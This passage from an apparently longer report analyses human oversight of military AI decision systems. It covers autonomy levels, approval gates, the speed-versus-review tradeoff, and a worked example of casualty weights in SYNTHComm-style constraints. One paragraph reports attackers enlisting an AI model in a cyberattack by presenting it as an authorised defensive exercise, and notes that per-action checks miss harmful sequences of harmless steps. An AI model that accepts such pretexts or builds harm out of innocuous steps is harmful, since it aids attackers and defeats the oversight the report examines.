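| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Validate it before use and limit it by doctrine |

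Most of the systems in this report belong at the first two levels of the model, which depend on officers to question what they see. The model has no rules for how long officers should do this or what evidence they should use, so a headquarters would still have to write its own.

Annett and Giordano vary the level of human involvement with the mission. High-risk situations get more of it, while urgent ones can use more autonomy with safeguards. This is sensible unless a situation is both high-risk and urgent. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the wrong decision either way could kill people. One way to handle such cases is to ask who set the deadline. The commander can extend a deadline set by the headquarters, which gives the staff time to check the advice. If the enemy set it, someone has to have decided beforehand what the system may do.

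In a Modern War Institute essay, Burak Oktenli describes a control that bases a system's permission to act on what the action would affect. The system could collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The control hands the decision to a person if it can no longer rely on its inputs, or if the proposed action does not match the system's own assessment. The operator sees only four outcomes: act, hand over, hold or abort.

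Oktenli also warns against checking each action separately, because a harmful sequence can consist of harmless steps. He cites a cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got an AI model to take part by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. The same problem develops more slowly in headquarters, where one officer lowers a threshold, another adds names to a tracking list and a third shortens the check, and each change looks minor. Somebody should review the changes together, perhaps once a week, and ask whether the commander would have approved them as a single order.

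Pfaff makes the simpler recommendation that designers should mark the points where a person has to intervene, particularly where uncertainty coincides with strategic consequences. The case of the Chinese ship would have met both conditions, since the claim about its cargo was unverified and acting on it risked a clash with a nuclear power.

### What the enemy does in the meantime

The best argument against these checks is that an enemy may not allow time for them. American officers often describe combat as a race through Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the faster side gains an advantage. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, who says AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must go through the loop.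 The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer praised Maven for replacing work done in eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

In current American targeting practice, humans initiate actions. NDTV reports that the revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Oktenli wants strong controls but accepts that slowing machines to human speed would give the advantage to an adversary who does not slow down.

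Five reviewers need about five hours to get through the tiered list, but a rocket launcher might stay in place for only ten minutes after firing. If the launcher is reviewed in turn, it will be gone, and it may kill the commander's own soldiers the next time it fires. In the illustrative figures, reviewers who spend 15 minutes on every target also reject 18 correct ones a day, some of which could be launchers. Staffs that add a challenger, a log and a second reviewer may create a lot of paperwork without becoming any more sceptical.

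This argument is strong for the launcher but weak for most of the list. A drone has just watched the launcher fire, so the evidence is fresh and two minutes may be enough to check it. The launcher should go through a separate, faster queue. A building that has stood for 20 years can go through the slower queue, and the staff can check its record long before a war starts.

Pfaff disputes that speed is the right measure. He thinks an army gains its advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, rather than by deciding faster, and adapting requires feedback on what went wrong. A staff that approves 200 nominations in an hour and never learns which ones were mistakes will repeat those mistakes the next day. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", though he allowed that a country may not be able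 to go slowly.

Missile defence, and much of a war against an equally fast enemy, would leave too little time for most of these checks. The commander could still rehearse with planted errors and read the logs afterwards, but during the engagement she would have to rely on limits she had set in advance.

### Setting the limits in advance

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue that final human approval comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets. Approving every step would be too slow. They therefore want engineers to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide the system throughout, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

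The essay describes this with an analogy from signal processing. A(f) stands for the system's behaviour, divided into slow parts, such as the aim of the operation, and fast parts, such as reactions to a new threat. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some parts and dampens others according to priorities and acceptable risk, and the result is S(f), what the system does. The analogy is loose. The text defines S(f) as the resulting behaviour, but the diagram's caption calls it "supervisory constraints", and the essay does not explain how to measure the frequency of a commander's intent.

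The basic idea is clearer at the river crossing from the start of this report. Suppose that storming the bridge has a 90% chance of holding the crossing and would cost 60 casualties, while fording upstream has an 88% chance and would cost 20. A system that looks only at the chance of success puts the bridge first. The commander could tell it beforehand how much each casualty counts:

score = chance of success in percentage points − weight × casualties

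With a weight of 0.1, the bridge scores 84 and the ford 86, so the system recommends the ford. This corrects a fault that a final approval button could not, because the ranking now reflects the commander's priorities before she sees any options.

But somebody has to choose the weight. At 0.04, the bridge scores 87.6 and the ford 87.2, and the recommendation reverses. The person who chose the number, perhaps months earlier, did not know about this river, or that the field hospital would need the bridge the next morning. Annett and Giordano accept that authority moves from decisions in real time to "the design and calibration of decision environments". In their National Defense University essay, they write that high levels of autonomy bring a loss of deliberation at the point of action, and that human influence shrinks when it matters most. The version of SYNTHComm in that essay also keeps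 mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, but the Breaking Defense essay treats such checkpoints as part of the problem.

Armies have always set limits for situations they could not foresee, such as rules of engagement and the limits on civilian deaths in Gaza. But an officer can notice that a rule does not fit the case in front of her, while software will usually apply the weight it was given regardless. Limits in software also depend on the data. A rule against striking schools would not have protected the one in Minab, because the database listed it as a naval facility.

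Limits set in advance therefore work better alongside a checkpoint than as a replacement for one. In the river example, the ranking of the two plans reverses at a weight of 0.05. The system could test a range of weights around the given one and pause for the commander's decision whenever a small change reverses the ranking. She could quickly approve the ford if it came first at every plausible weight. If the order changed, she would know that the recommendation depended on somebody's estimate of what a casualty is worth, and could make that judgement herself.
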